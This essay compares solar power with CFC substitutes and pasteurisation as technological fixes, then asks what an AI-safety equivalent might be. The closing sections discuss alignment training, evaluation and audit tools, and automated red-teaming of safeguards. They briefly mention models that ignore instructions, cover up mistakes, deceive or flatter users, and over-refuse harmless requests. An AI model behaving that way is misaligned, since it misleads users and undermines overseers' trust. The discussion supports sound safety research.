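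Texas added more solar capacity in 2024 than any other American state, though not for the sake of the climate. In 2025 the state Senate passed several bills to restrict wind and solar power, but they failed in the House. Solar developers in Texas benefit from plenty of sun and open land, a competitive electricity market, and a grid operator that connects new plants quickly and accepts that it will sometimes have to limit their output.

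But developers in Texas also collected federal tax credits, and they used a grid that politicians had chosen to enlarge. In 2005 the legislature started a programme to build power lines to the windy west of the state, which eventually cost electricity customers about $7 billion. Texas is therefore good evidence that solar power can spread without a public that cares about emissions, but much weaker evidence that it can spread without public money.

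### The United States withdraws its tax credits

A better test began in July 2025, when Congress cut short the tax credits for wind and solar power, the main federal subsidy for both. To qualify, a project must have started construction by 4 July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027. The credit for household systems expired at the end of 2025.

American renewable power has kept growing so far. It supplied 27.6% of the country's electricity in the first nine months of 2026, up from 25.7% a year earlier, according to Sustainability Online's *Renewables generated 27.6% of US electricity in year to date* (2026). But nearly all of that electricity came from plants that developers had planned and financed with the credit, and the July deadline gave them a reason to start early, so the growth does not show that the subsidy had become unnecessary. The years after 2027 will provide much better evidence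 of how the market performs without it.

The Energy Transitions Commission judges that federal action stops the American transition from accelerating but doesn't stop it entirely. That seems about right on present evidence. Besides withdrawing a subsidy, the federal government has made permits harder to get, and a developer can't overcome a refused permit by offering cheaper electricity. The second premise is about governments that do nothing, but some governments will actively obstruct the transition.

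The reversal of American climate policy, including the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, seems likely to have a modest effect on the climate. UNEP estimated in 2025 that it would add about 0.1°C to projected warming, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The effect would presumably be larger if China did the same. One large country's change of government has not undone the worldwide growth of solar power, which supports the idea that cheap technology can withstand political change.

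### Cheap electricity and profitable power plants

The geographer Brett Christophers argues in *The Price Is Wrong* (2024) that solar power won't necessarily spread by itself just because it is cheap, since companies build power plants to make a profit and low costs don't guarantee one. All the solar farms in a region produce at the same time, so on a sunny day they push down the market price they all receive for electricity.

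Suppose a solar farm has to earn $40 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs and a gas plant has to earn $60. The market price averages $55, but it falls to $25 in the sunny hours when the solar farm produces its power. The solar farm then loses $15 on every megawatt-hour, even though it is the cheaper plant, and each new solar farm lowers the sunny-hour price further. Banks are therefore reluctant to lend unless someone guarantees the price. Christophers concludes that renewable power still depends on government support in one form or another, and that public ownership would be a better way to build it.

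One reply is that investors have kept building solar anyway. *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that the world added a record 647 GW of solar capacity in 2025. But more than half of the growth was in China, where the state steers investment, so the world total can't refute an argument about private profit.

Batteries are a better answer to low midday prices. Their operators buy cheap electricity at midday and sell it in the evening, which raises the price solar farms receive. If battery costs keep falling at the current rate, this could solve much of the problem. Rooftop systems avoid it altogether, because a Pakistani mill that uses its own solar power saves the full retail price of the electricity it would otherwise have bought, regardless of the wholesale price at noon.

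Private contracts can also provide the certainty that banks want, since large companies often agree to buy a solar farm's output for ten years or more. Even so, the Energy Transitions Commission, which is enthusiastic about the economics of solar power, recommends long-term contracts to support low-cost renewables. Christophers seems right that large solar farms need someone to take on the risk of low prices, but less persuasive in suggesting that this must remain the government's job everywhere.

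### Adding clean power and removing fossil fuel

Building solar farms doesn't lower emissions if the coal plants keep running as before. In 2025, growth in clean power caused fossil-fuel generation to fall for the first time, though the fall was tiny. Earlier declines had followed recessions and other shocks. The figures below, from Ember, show how the world's electricity changed between 2024 and 2025.

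| | Change in TWh |
|---|---|
| Electricity demand | +849 |
| Solar | +636 |
| Wind | +205 |
| Nuclear and other low-carbon sources | +46 |
| Coal | −63 |
| Gas and other fossil fuels | +25 |

Low-carbon generation grew by 887 TWh, but demand rose by 849 TWh, so only 38 TWh replaced existing fossil generation. The rest still helped, because coal and gas plants would otherwise have met much of the new demand.

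The fall in fossil generation is a small difference between two large numbers, the growth in clean power and the growth in demand, so a small change in either can alter it greatly. If the growth in clean power had been 10% larger, the fall would have more than tripled, to about 127 TWh. If the growth in demand had been 5% larger, there would have been no fall at all. The growth of solar power supports the optimists, but a single year can easily mislead. India's fossil generation fell by 52 TWh in 2025, partly because good rain fed its hydroelectric dams and demand grew unusually slowly. China's fell by 56 TWh, while the rest of the world's rose by about 70 TWh.

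Solar power can outbid new coal plants more easily than it can force existing ones to close early. The owner of an existing plant has already paid to build it, so a new solar farm has to cost less than the plant's fuel and upkeep alone, and the grid may still need the plant after sunset. The Energy Transitions Commission notes that most new energy infrastructure in many regions is already clean, which leaves old plants, especially in Asia, as the main difficulty.

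Clean technology is also slowing the rise in total emissions, but not yet enough to stop it. Researchers at the University of East Anglia estimate that solar and wind power avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报, 2026) reports. They expect economic growth and changes in energy use to add about 2.6 billion tonnes to yearly emissions between 2025 and 2028. Growth in solar power, wind power and electric cars would offset about 1.6 billion tonnes of this on current trends, or 2 billion with faster deployment, so emissions would still rise in both cases.

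Emissions from fossil fuels and cement will nevertheless probably fall in 2026, by 0.4%, to 38.2 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Emissions from oil dropped by 1.9% because war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. Emissions from coal, which solar power competes with most directly, rose by 0.6%. The projection is uncertain enough that total emissions could rise slightly, as Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) explains.

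Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook* raises the possibility that carbon dioxide emissions peaked in 2025. Glen Peters, who helps produce the Global Carbon Project's figures, objects that a one-year drop is not a peak unless structural change drives it. His caution seems justified, since coal is still rising and oil is falling because of a war. The crisis could still make the drop last, since the IEA finds that many countries now want to electrify to depend less on imported fuel. However, the UN climate conference in November 2026 failed to agree on a target for electrification.

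### What solar panels don't reach

Electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy that people and businesses consume, and solar supplies less than a tenth of that electricity. Most cars, ships, boilers and furnaces still burn fuel. The Energy Transitions Commission calculates that clean electricity met only around 40% of the growth in the world's energy demand in 2025, even though it met all the growth in electricity demand.

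Cheap solar power can cut some of the remaining emissions indirectly. Electric cars let it compete with oil, and Ember estimates that they displaced 1.8 million barrels a day in 2025. In its summary of the same report, the Energy Transitions Commission estimates that clean electricity could remove around 60% of global emissions at little or no extra cost, mostly from power generation and road transport. The other 40% comes from aviation, shipping, industrial heat and farming, where clean methods cost more or are not yet ready.

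The reasons differ by industry, and the price of electricity is only one of them. A battery that could power an airliner across an ocean would be so heavy that the plane could carry few passengers. Steelmakers use coal to strip oxygen from iron ore as well as to provide heat. Cement makers heat limestone, which releases carbon dioxide from the rock itself, whatever the source of the heat. The methane and nitrous oxide from cattle, rice fields and fertiliser do not come from generating electricity.

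Cheap electricity would help cut some industrial emissions, for example by lowering the cost of hydrogen for steelmaking. But customers can't tell clean steel from dirty steel and have no reason to pay more for it, so the market alone gives steelmakers little reason to change. Companies have announced roughly 1,000 clean industrial projects worldwide, but fewer than a fifth have reached a final investment decision. The Energy Transitions Commission thinks the rest will need more policy support, including carbon prices. Cutting emissions in these industries still depends on politics, much as it did before solar power became cheap.

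Cheap solar power also does not address emissions from forests. Total carbon dioxide emissions will probably reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, despite the fall in fossil emissions, because of peat fires and damage to forests in Southeast Asia.

### How much of the problem has the price solved?

Solar and wind power avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025. Without them, emissions from fossil fuels and cement would have been about 42.5 billion tonnes, so together they cut the total by about a tenth. Solar produced about half of their combined output. If a unit of electricity from either source avoids the same amount of carbon, solar cut these emissions by roughly 5%. This is a generous estimate of the effect of low prices, because it includes panels bought with subsidies.

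More hopefully, projected warming has fallen since countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. The world was then heading for 3–3.5°C, according to *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, an account of UNEP's work in the Vietnamese magazine Tạp chí Môi trường. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that UNEP now projects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. The IEA's outlook projects at least 2.4°C.

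From the middle of the old range to UNEP's figure for current policies, projected warming has fallen about a third of the way to 2°C, or a quarter of the way to 1.5°C. Cheap solar power caused some of this fall, but so did carbon prices, efficiency rules and the closure of coal plants, and UNEP has changed its method of calculation over the same period. These projections also assume that governments keep their existing policies, so they are not estimates of what the market would do alone.

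Cheap solar power will probably cut emissions a good deal more than it has so far, since most of the panels worth installing at today's prices have not yet been installed. But returning warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century, after a temporary overshoot, would require greenhouse gas emissions to fall by 45% by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Current pledges would cut them by 11–15%. Cheap solar power makes the 45% cut much more affordable, but governments would still have to build the grids, close the coal plants and find a way to pay for clean steel.

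## When has a technical fix been enough for a global problem?

Solar power has made climate change easier to deal with, but it hasn't been enough on its own. Two older technologies came closer to solving the problems they addressed. Substitutes for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer stopped most of the damage at its source, and pasteurisation made milk safe to drink. Laws were still needed to solve these problems fully, and chemical companies held back most of the substitutes until they expected regulation.

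### Weinberg's case for fixes

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, popularised the phrase "technological fix". In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that social problems are harder than technical ones because solving them means persuading many people to behave differently, while technical problems require far fewer decisions. He thought organising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. He therefore looked for technologies that would either remove a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes or make it easier to solve.

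One of his examples was the intrauterine device, which a woman has to decide on only once, whereas the contraceptive pill works only if she stays motivated every day. Another, which he took from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, was that safer cars would reduce traffic deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully. He also credited the hydrogen bomb with keeping a partial peace, because it made a large war suicidal without making anyone more tolerant.

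Weinberg conceded to his critics that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, as the bomb had done. He concluded that "technology will never replace social engineering", though it could buy time and give reformers more options.

His forecasts also give reason for caution, since an expert's confidence that a fix is coming is fairly weak evidence that it will arrive. He had little doubt that within ten to twenty years huge nuclear-powered plants would be desalinating seawater on dry coasts around the world. Desalination did spread, but mostly without nuclear power, which never became as cheap as he expected.

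### Sarewitz and Nelson's three conditions

Weinberg offered no test for telling promising fixes from unpromising ones. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed one in the journal *Nature* in 2008. They compared vaccination, where research has brought great progress, with the teaching of reading, where it has brought little. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* gives their three conditions:

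1. The technology largely embodies the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution. A vaccine deals with almost everything that matters for preventing a disease, so it works even in what they called "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". A reading method has to work through teachers, training and schools, which differ from place to place.
2. People can judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines so plainly prevent disease that doctors, parents, schools and insurers can all coordinate around them. No method of teaching reading has won lasting acceptance, and there is no compelling evidence that methods have improved over a century.
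3. Research improves a standardised technical core that already exists. The first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom more than two centuries ago, and researchers have been refining the idea ever since. They have nothing comparable to refine in the teaching of reading.

Vaccines show how much a technical fix can do. Pielke reports in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that measles killed more than 2.6 million people in 1963 and 95,000 in 2017.

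The conditions don't guarantee success, and inventors have sometimes succeeded without them. *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* gives the example of Alessandro Volta, who made the first electric battery with no established theory or standard technique to build on. The paper recommends using the conditions to screen out unpromising research. In its mathematical version, a technology that completely fails any one condition scores zero, so this screen might well have rejected the battery. The conditions seem more useful for showing where to expect steady progress than for ruling out research.

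They also concern whether research will produce something that works, which is a separate question from whether people will use it. Axios' *COVID vaccines show the promise — and limits — of technofixes* (2021) pointed out that even COVID-19 vaccines did less than they could have where people distrusted them or international politics kept them from arriving. The history of the ozone layer shows that a fix can work and still have no buyers, which is a more basic difficulty.

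### Why CFC substitutes stayed on the shelf

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

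Companies began to abandon CFCs before governments required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large American maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols from 1978. World production dipped, but it was climbing again by the early 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam were growing, and consumers could not easily avoid CFCs in those products.

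DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, began looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s and found several. It then stopped funding the research (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". In September 1986, DuPont said publicly that neither the market nor regulation had given it a reason to commercialise most of them. It thought companies could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years with the right incentives.

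By then DuPont wanted those incentives. British scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and people in the industry expected strict American regulation. CFCs had also become a poor business, with too many factories and flat prices. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the engineering skill to make them. The result was what Maxwell and Briscoe call a coalition of "the green and the greedy", in which DuPont allied with environmentalists.

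Customers had little reason to resist, because CFCs were a small part of the price of the products they bought. If the chemical makes up 1% of the price of a refrigerator, a substitute that costs ten times as much raises the price by only 9%. But a manufacturer wouldn't voluntarily pay the extra 9% while its competitors didn't, so DuPont needed governments to create the market for substitutes.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

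In 1987 a group of mostly rich countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998. Because of this schedule, chemical companies could count on having customers for substitutes. DuPont cared that the rules also covered its European rivals, because American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result of the earlier American aerosol ban.

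The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members and threatened to ban imports of products made with CFCs. A country could not easily profit by staying out and selling cheap CFC refrigerators to members, and each new member made staying out more costly. Any AI treaty would need a comparable way to deal with countries that refuse to join.

Trade threats alone might have seemed unfair to poorer countries. Industrialised countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, but use elsewhere was growing quickly enough to endanger the agreement. In London in 1990, rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the switch away from CFCs. They also promised access to the new technology but refused to make companies license it. This refusal protected the profits that had brought DuPont into the coalition.

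Production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80% within about a decade of the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since ratified. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to a 2022 assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, according to Wang (2026), *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

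The fix created a new problem, as Weinberg would have expected. Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete ozone but can trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. In 2016, governments agreed to phase down HFCs through the Kigali Amendment. This should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

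Governments also have to keep paying attention to the ozone layer. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and emissions of chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay its recovery by up to ten years. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the network of instruments tracking the ozone layer is shrinking. With fewer measurements, it is harder to tell whether the fix is still working.

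### Did the substitutes come before the regulation?

The Montreal Protocol would support the solar argument if companies already had substitutes ready in 1987, because the agreement would then have merely ratified a change that technology had made easy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took roughly this view, writing that American manufacturers had already begun to switch. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the agreement had pushed industry into work it had considered impossible two years earlier.

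*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) tested these accounts with patents and scientific articles. It compared 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs with molecules that had similar industrial uses but were unrelated to ozone. The two groups should have responded the same way to general trends in the chemical industry, so any difference after 1987 would suggest an effect of the agreement.

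Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not growing. Afterwards, patents rose by 400% and articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. A different statistical method, which combines several comparison molecules to match the substitutes more closely, gives smaller increases of about 135% and 180%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but patenting more than doubled even by the lower estimate.

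Dugoua found that patents rose gradually after the agreement, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had finished their inventions earlier and kept them secret, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as the agreement created a market, and the count would have jumped at once. Pressure from worried consumers doesn't seem to explain the rise either, because patents rose about as much for substitutes that never appear in consumer appliances.

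Her method can't fully separate the agreement's effect from that of other events that affected only CFC substitutes, such as new evidence about the ozone hole or the prospect of strict American rules. It is safer to credit the surge to the regulation companies expected, of which the agreement was the most important part.

Both sides of the dispute were partly right. Chemists had known the candidate replacements for CFCs on paper for decades, and DuPont had identified the promising ones by 1980. But companies still had to test them for toxicity, work out how to manufacture them and adapt thousands of products. They did most of this after governments gave them an incentive.

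As substitutes improved, governments found it easier to tighten the rules. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the 50% cut into a complete ban and added other chemicals. Some of the best alternatives were ones DuPont hadn't planned to sell. Electronics companies saw that a ban was coming and switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or found ways to avoid cleaning them.

### Safe milk

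Pasteurisation spread much further without a law. Nineteenth-century city milk carried tuberculosis, typhoid and other infections, and heating it for long enough kills the germs. In 1893 Nathan Straus, a co-owner of the department store Macy's, began opening depots in New York that sold pasteurised milk to poor families below cost. The depots were private charity rather than political support, but like Germany's feed-in tariff, they created a market before the product was profitable. Once the depots had shown that people would buy pasteurised milk, commercial dairies invested in the equipment and brought down the cost.

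Cities then made pasteurisation compulsory, beginning with Chicago in 1908. By then dairies could afford it, and the requirement mostly affected those that had not yet adopted it. The law was still needed, partly because a dairy could save money by skipping the heating or doing it badly, and customers couldn't see the difference. Some doctors also believed that heating made milk less nourishing. Milk-borne typhoid fell sharply afterwards, but cities were also cleaning up their water in those decades, so pasteurisation accounts for only part of the overall decline in typhoid.

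Charity and commerce could spread safe milk so widely because parents who bought it were protecting their own children. Someone who buys a refrigerator without CFCs gets much the same refrigerator, and everyone shares the benefit to the ozone layer. This difference probably explains why the market for safe milk developed before legislation, while the market for CFC substitutes developed after it.

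### How does solar power score?

All three technologies meet Sarewitz and Nelson's conditions fairly well. They differ more on the factor in the last row of the table, which isn't one of those conditions.

| | CFC substitutes | Pasteurised milk | Solar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodies the link between problem and solution | Yes: they do the same job with little or no harm to ozone | Yes: heat kills the germs | Partly: panels produce clean electricity, but emissions fall only if people burn less fuel |
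| Clear criteria for success | Yes: instruments measure ozone and chlorine | Yes: bacteria counts and outbreaks | Mostly: a meter records the electricity, but avoided emissions have to be estimated |
| Standardised core to improve | Yes: molecules closely related to CFCs | Yes: heating | Yes: the silicon cell, in use since the 1950s |
| The buyer's own reason to adopt it | Almost none without regulation | Safer milk for the family | Cheaper electricity in many places |

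Solar power's weakness as a technical fix is that it acts on climate change only indirectly. A vaccine acts on the disease itself, but a solar panel helps only by displacing fossil fuel and doesn't remove the carbon dioxide already in the air. The success of remedies for misalignment may be harder to judge, because no instrument measures misalignment as a meter measures electricity.

Sarewitz and Nelson applied their conditions to climate change and concluded, according to Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes*, that research should focus on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Air capture does meet one of their conditions better than solar power, because it acts directly on the carbon dioxide in the air. But solar power has since spread across the world, while air capture still removes only a tiny fraction of yearly emissions.

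They were advising governments on research, not predicting sales, and governments gave air capture far less support than solar power. Still, the result suggests adding a fourth condition to the list, that people would want what the technology produces even if the problem didn't exist. Solar panels meet this condition, but air capture produces a cleaner atmosphere, which everyone shares and nobody has a private reason to buy.

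### Three relationships between a fix and politics

A technical fix can make politics unnecessary, make it easier, or result from it. The solar argument depends on the first of these claims, which is the strongest. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the reasoning for climate diplomacy: if clean technology costs less than dirty fuel, every country will want it and "there will be no burden to be shared".

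A technical fix can solve a problem without politics if enough people would buy it without subsidies or rules, even if they didn't care about the problem. Eyeglasses easily meet this test because the buyer is the one who sees better. Global problems are harder because most of the harm falls on other people, so a fix meets the test only if it gives buyers something else they want, as solar panels do with cheap electricity.

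Some technical fixes leave a law or treaty necessary but make it easier to pass and obey. Pasteurisation did this for milk regulation, and Newman expected clean technology to do the same, arguing that technical achievements make policy achievements possible. These fixes fit the second half of Weinberg's definition of a technological fix, in which a technology changes a problem enough to make it easier to solve.

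A fix is a product of politics if it would have stayed in the laboratory, or arrived much later, without public money or regulation. CFC substitutes clearly fit this description, and solar power largely does. Such a fix can still reduce the need for politics afterwards. The Montreal Protocol brought substitutes to market, and the substitutes then made a complete ban cheap enough to agree on. Solar power has reduced the need for politics further than CFC substitutes did, because people in places like Pakistan now buy it without much encouragement.

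Whether to give up on politics depends on how far along the technology already is. Someone who looks only at Pakistan today could conclude that politics was never needed, though Germany in 2000 could suggest that it always will be. Before a fix exists or has buyers, waiting for the market may take a long time, as it did for CFC substitutes between 1980 and 1986.

### The charge of solutionism

Some critics object to technical fixes even when they work. Pi (2025), in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, describes solutionism as the habit of turning to technical solutions without examining the assumptions and power structures behind a problem. One of Weinberg's own examples illustrates this concern. He mentioned, as a fanciful possibility, giving air conditioners and free electricity to every Black family in Watts, the Los Angeles neighbourhood where riots had broken out in 1965,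 on the theory that hot weather leads to riots. Even if this had prevented riots, it would not have addressed the poverty and mistreatment that had made people angry.

A related complaint is that technical fixes are attractive because they let people avoid sacrifices. An article in The New Republic makes this point about enthusiasm for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Voters who expect a machine to solve the problem later may do less about it now.

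Defenders of technical fixes answer that the alternative is often worse or doesn't exist. Pielke asks readers to imagine the pandemic with no tools except lockdowns, masks and distancing, which were already dividing people bitterly. He also quotes Sarewitz and Nelson's view that a good fix solves the problem while letting people keep their different values and interests. They wrote that it offers "technical resolution" and not "moral absolution". Weinberg asked what right experts had to tell people to give up green lawns if there was another way to supply the water.

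The ozone and milk cases give the defenders some support. Substitutes for CFCs led governments to tighten the rules. Some reformers feared that pasteurisation would excuse dirty farms, but health officials kept inspecting them. But both are success stories, so they can't show how often the promise of a fix has delayed action on other problems.

Pi's objection is harder to answer for AI than for ozone. People wanted refrigerators and deodorant and were happy to have them without CFCs, so nobody had to debate whether these products should exist. Pi complains that AI safety research treats artificial general intelligence (AI that surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks) as inevitable. Researchers then ask how to make it safe but neglect to ask whether anyone should build it, and the companies building it fund some of their work. Technology that made these systems safer could still benefit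 people who want development to stop, but it wouldn't answer their objection.

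## What would be the AI equivalent of a solar panel, and could anyone tell that it works?

A solar panel can replace a coal plant because both make electricity, and the coal plant's carbon dioxide is only a by-product. AI offers fewer chances for this kind of substitution because the capability that customers pay for is often what makes a system dangerous. A model that can find flaws in a company's software so that the company can fix them can also find those flaws for a thief. Removing that skill would remove both the danger and the service the company pays for.

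Most AI safety work therefore adds something to a model rather than replacing it. The closest comparison in the energy industry is the scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from the smoke of a coal plant. Scrubbers helped reduce acid rain, but they are expensive and use some of the plant's electricity without generating any. Power companies installed them mainly because laws limited sulphur emissions. Cheaper scrubbers would have made those laws easier to pass, but few owners would have bought a scrubber without the laws.

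An AI equivalent of the solar panel is more plausible for misalignment than for misuse. Hardly anyone wants a model that ignores instructions or covers up its mistakes, just as hardly anyone wants the carbon dioxide that comes with burning fossil fuels. A developer could in principle remove the misalignment and keep everything the customer is paying for. This is harder to imagine for misuse, because the dangerous ability is what the user wants.

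### One technology with many uses

A country can tackle climate change in pieces, replacing its coal plants first, then its cars, and leaving aircraft until last. Frontier AI is harder to divide because developers train one general model and sell it to programmers, teachers, banks and biologists. Google's safety report on a single model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has sections on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. There is no separate "dirty" model for dangerous work that a clean competitor could drive out of the market.

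Having one technology also lets a developer who finds a better alignment method give the improved model to every user on the same day. Solar power spread slowly because workers had to make, ship and install every panel. But a flaw in the alignment method spreads just as fast as an improvement, to every product that relies on the model.

### Alignment built into training

Alignment methods are the closest thing to a substitute that developers already use. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text. They then train it on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly. These later stages make the model useful and shape how it behaves. If they worked perfectly, customers could switch from a misaligned model to an aligned one with the same abilities and lose nothing.

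Such methods could become cheap because they consist mostly of knowledge, which developers would apply in training stages they already pay for. Google researchers concluded in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* that supervised fine-tuning is a promising place to improve the safety of Gemini models. Their tests counted both unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful. Without the second count, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

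It is less clear that experience with alignment accumulates as it does with solar panels. Thinner silicon saved money in 2001 and still did in 2012, but an alignment method that works on this year's model has to work again on next year's, which will be more capable and may fail in new ways. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release, writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that alignment "is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will behave as intended.

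### Cheap evaluation and private audits

The comment about no longer needing political will was a reply to *Building technology to drive AI governance* (2026), by Jacob Steinhardt. He co-founded Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for testing AI models, so he is recommending the kind of work he does.

Steinhardt recommends that people with technical skills who want AI to go well build technology that changes what outsiders can observe and how much good behaviour costs. He argues that safety research inside AI companies does little to change the companies' incentives, because leaders under commercial pressure decide how much of it to use. He also considers going into politics, but says that means competing with many experienced people.

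He puts measurement first because it can show where a problem is heading, as records of temperature and carbon dioxide did for climate policy. For AI, he points to METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions for a user) can complete alone. METR defines a task's length as the time a person would need, and found that the length agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

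Measurement can also embarrass people into acting. Once satellites could trace methane leaks to particular oil and gas sites, operators began repairing major leaks within days of detection. Steinhardt would like similar public scores for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because AI companies already advertise their chatbot leaderboard rankings.

Rules depend on measurement too. The chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, made American fuel-economy standards possible because every test could be run the same way. Under European and Californian law, AI developers are now expected to test their most advanced models, but without standard tests each developer largely decides how to measure its own models.

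Steinhardt also proposes lowering costs, citing solar power and Wright's law. Thorough tests of AI agents are expensive. METR often spends months of staff time on one set of tests because it has to time people on the same tasks, run many trials and work out why agents succeeded or failed. Transluce's Docent software speeds up that analysis. Steinhardt reports that costs have fallen and quality has improved as more people have used it, consistent with Wright's law, but he gives no figures to compare with the fall in solar costs.

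Better technology can also remove a trade-off, as electric cars did by letting people cut emissions without giving up convenience. Auditors want to inspect AI models, training data and logs, but companies worry about exposing their trade secrets. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer's hardware, could run an auditor's tests on a model without letting the auditor copy it. Cryptographic proofs could let a company demonstrate facts about its training process without revealing the details.

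Some evidence suggests that machines can take over the work of testing. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system met the goal in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and the system looks for failures that are fairly easy to recognise, in which forbidden material gets past a filter.

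Cheap evaluation would replace expensive evaluation or, more often, provide evaluation where there is none. It would not replace a dangerous model, because someone still has to act on the result. Steinhardt hopes that once testing is cheap, market forces and worries about liability will lead people to act, but liability depends on the law. He also finds that most customers want tests for offensive or false answers, while demand for tests of deceptive behaviour over long tasks is only beginning. He compares working on these harder tests now to investing in solar power before the market reached a tipping point, though governments paid for much of that investment.

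Steinhardt's essay is therefore more political than the comment beneath it. He thinks voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI and mainly lack the tools to do it well. Reuel, Soder and colleagues had reached a similar view in *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024), which compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of research. Many of the rules depended on techniques that did not exist, including a robust test of whether a model is harmless. One reader of Steinhardt's essay added that governments can also fund such tools or require companies to develop them, which is roughly how substitutes for CFCs reached the market.

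### A safer kind of AI

A full substitute would be a different, inherently safer kind of AI that replaces today's general-purpose agents. It might answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, or work in a way that people could read and check. It would presumably become cheap as today's agents did, through heavy investment and a growing market.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted in a LessWrong discussion that anyone could make such a design competitive enough. Another participant agreed and found the whole strategy suspect. This participant argued that when a profitable technology harms the public, the usual responses are to reduce the harm, add safeguards or restrict the technology. Developing a safer but slightly less competitive replacement, in this view, assumes that people can steer technology much more than they can. Plastic billiard balls helped save elephants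 mainly because they were far cheaper than ivory ones.

The sceptic then considered energy technologies that might serve as precedents. Fusion was always predicted to be thirty years away. Nuclear fission worked, but nobody had developed it to protect the climate. Wind needed large subsidies and probably always would. Solar was the best example, but it supplied only about 2% of the world's energy. Someone replied that renewables had already made huge progress, reaching around 40% in the European Union. The sceptic answered that this figure was for electricity in one region. The sceptic added that even if solar did solve climate change, that would not show that deliberate policy was responsible, and guessed that subsidies had made little difference.

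The sceptic was right about solar's share of energy, which is still a little under 2%. But solar output is growing so fast that its present share is a poor guide to its eventual share. The guess about subsidies looks worse, given what the detailed studies of solar costs found.

A third view in the discussion was that a slightly less competitive substitute can succeed, but the same effort would usually achieve more if it went into safeguards or regulation. This seems to me the most defensible position for AI, because a less capable model gives worse answers, and running it for longer or in many copies helps with some tasks but often doesn't make up for the difference. By contrast, an inefficient solar panel still makes perfectly good electricity, and a buyer who needs more can add panels.

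Solar power also had early customers with few alternatives, such as telephone companies with equipment far from the grid. A safer kind of AI might find similar customers in medicine or in running power grids, where mistakes can do serious damage and a buyer may accept less capability in return for firmer guarantees. Those sales could pay for a lot of development, but they wouldn't stop anyone from building more capable AI. Users could also make a question-answering system less safe by connecting it to a program that carries out whatever it recommends.

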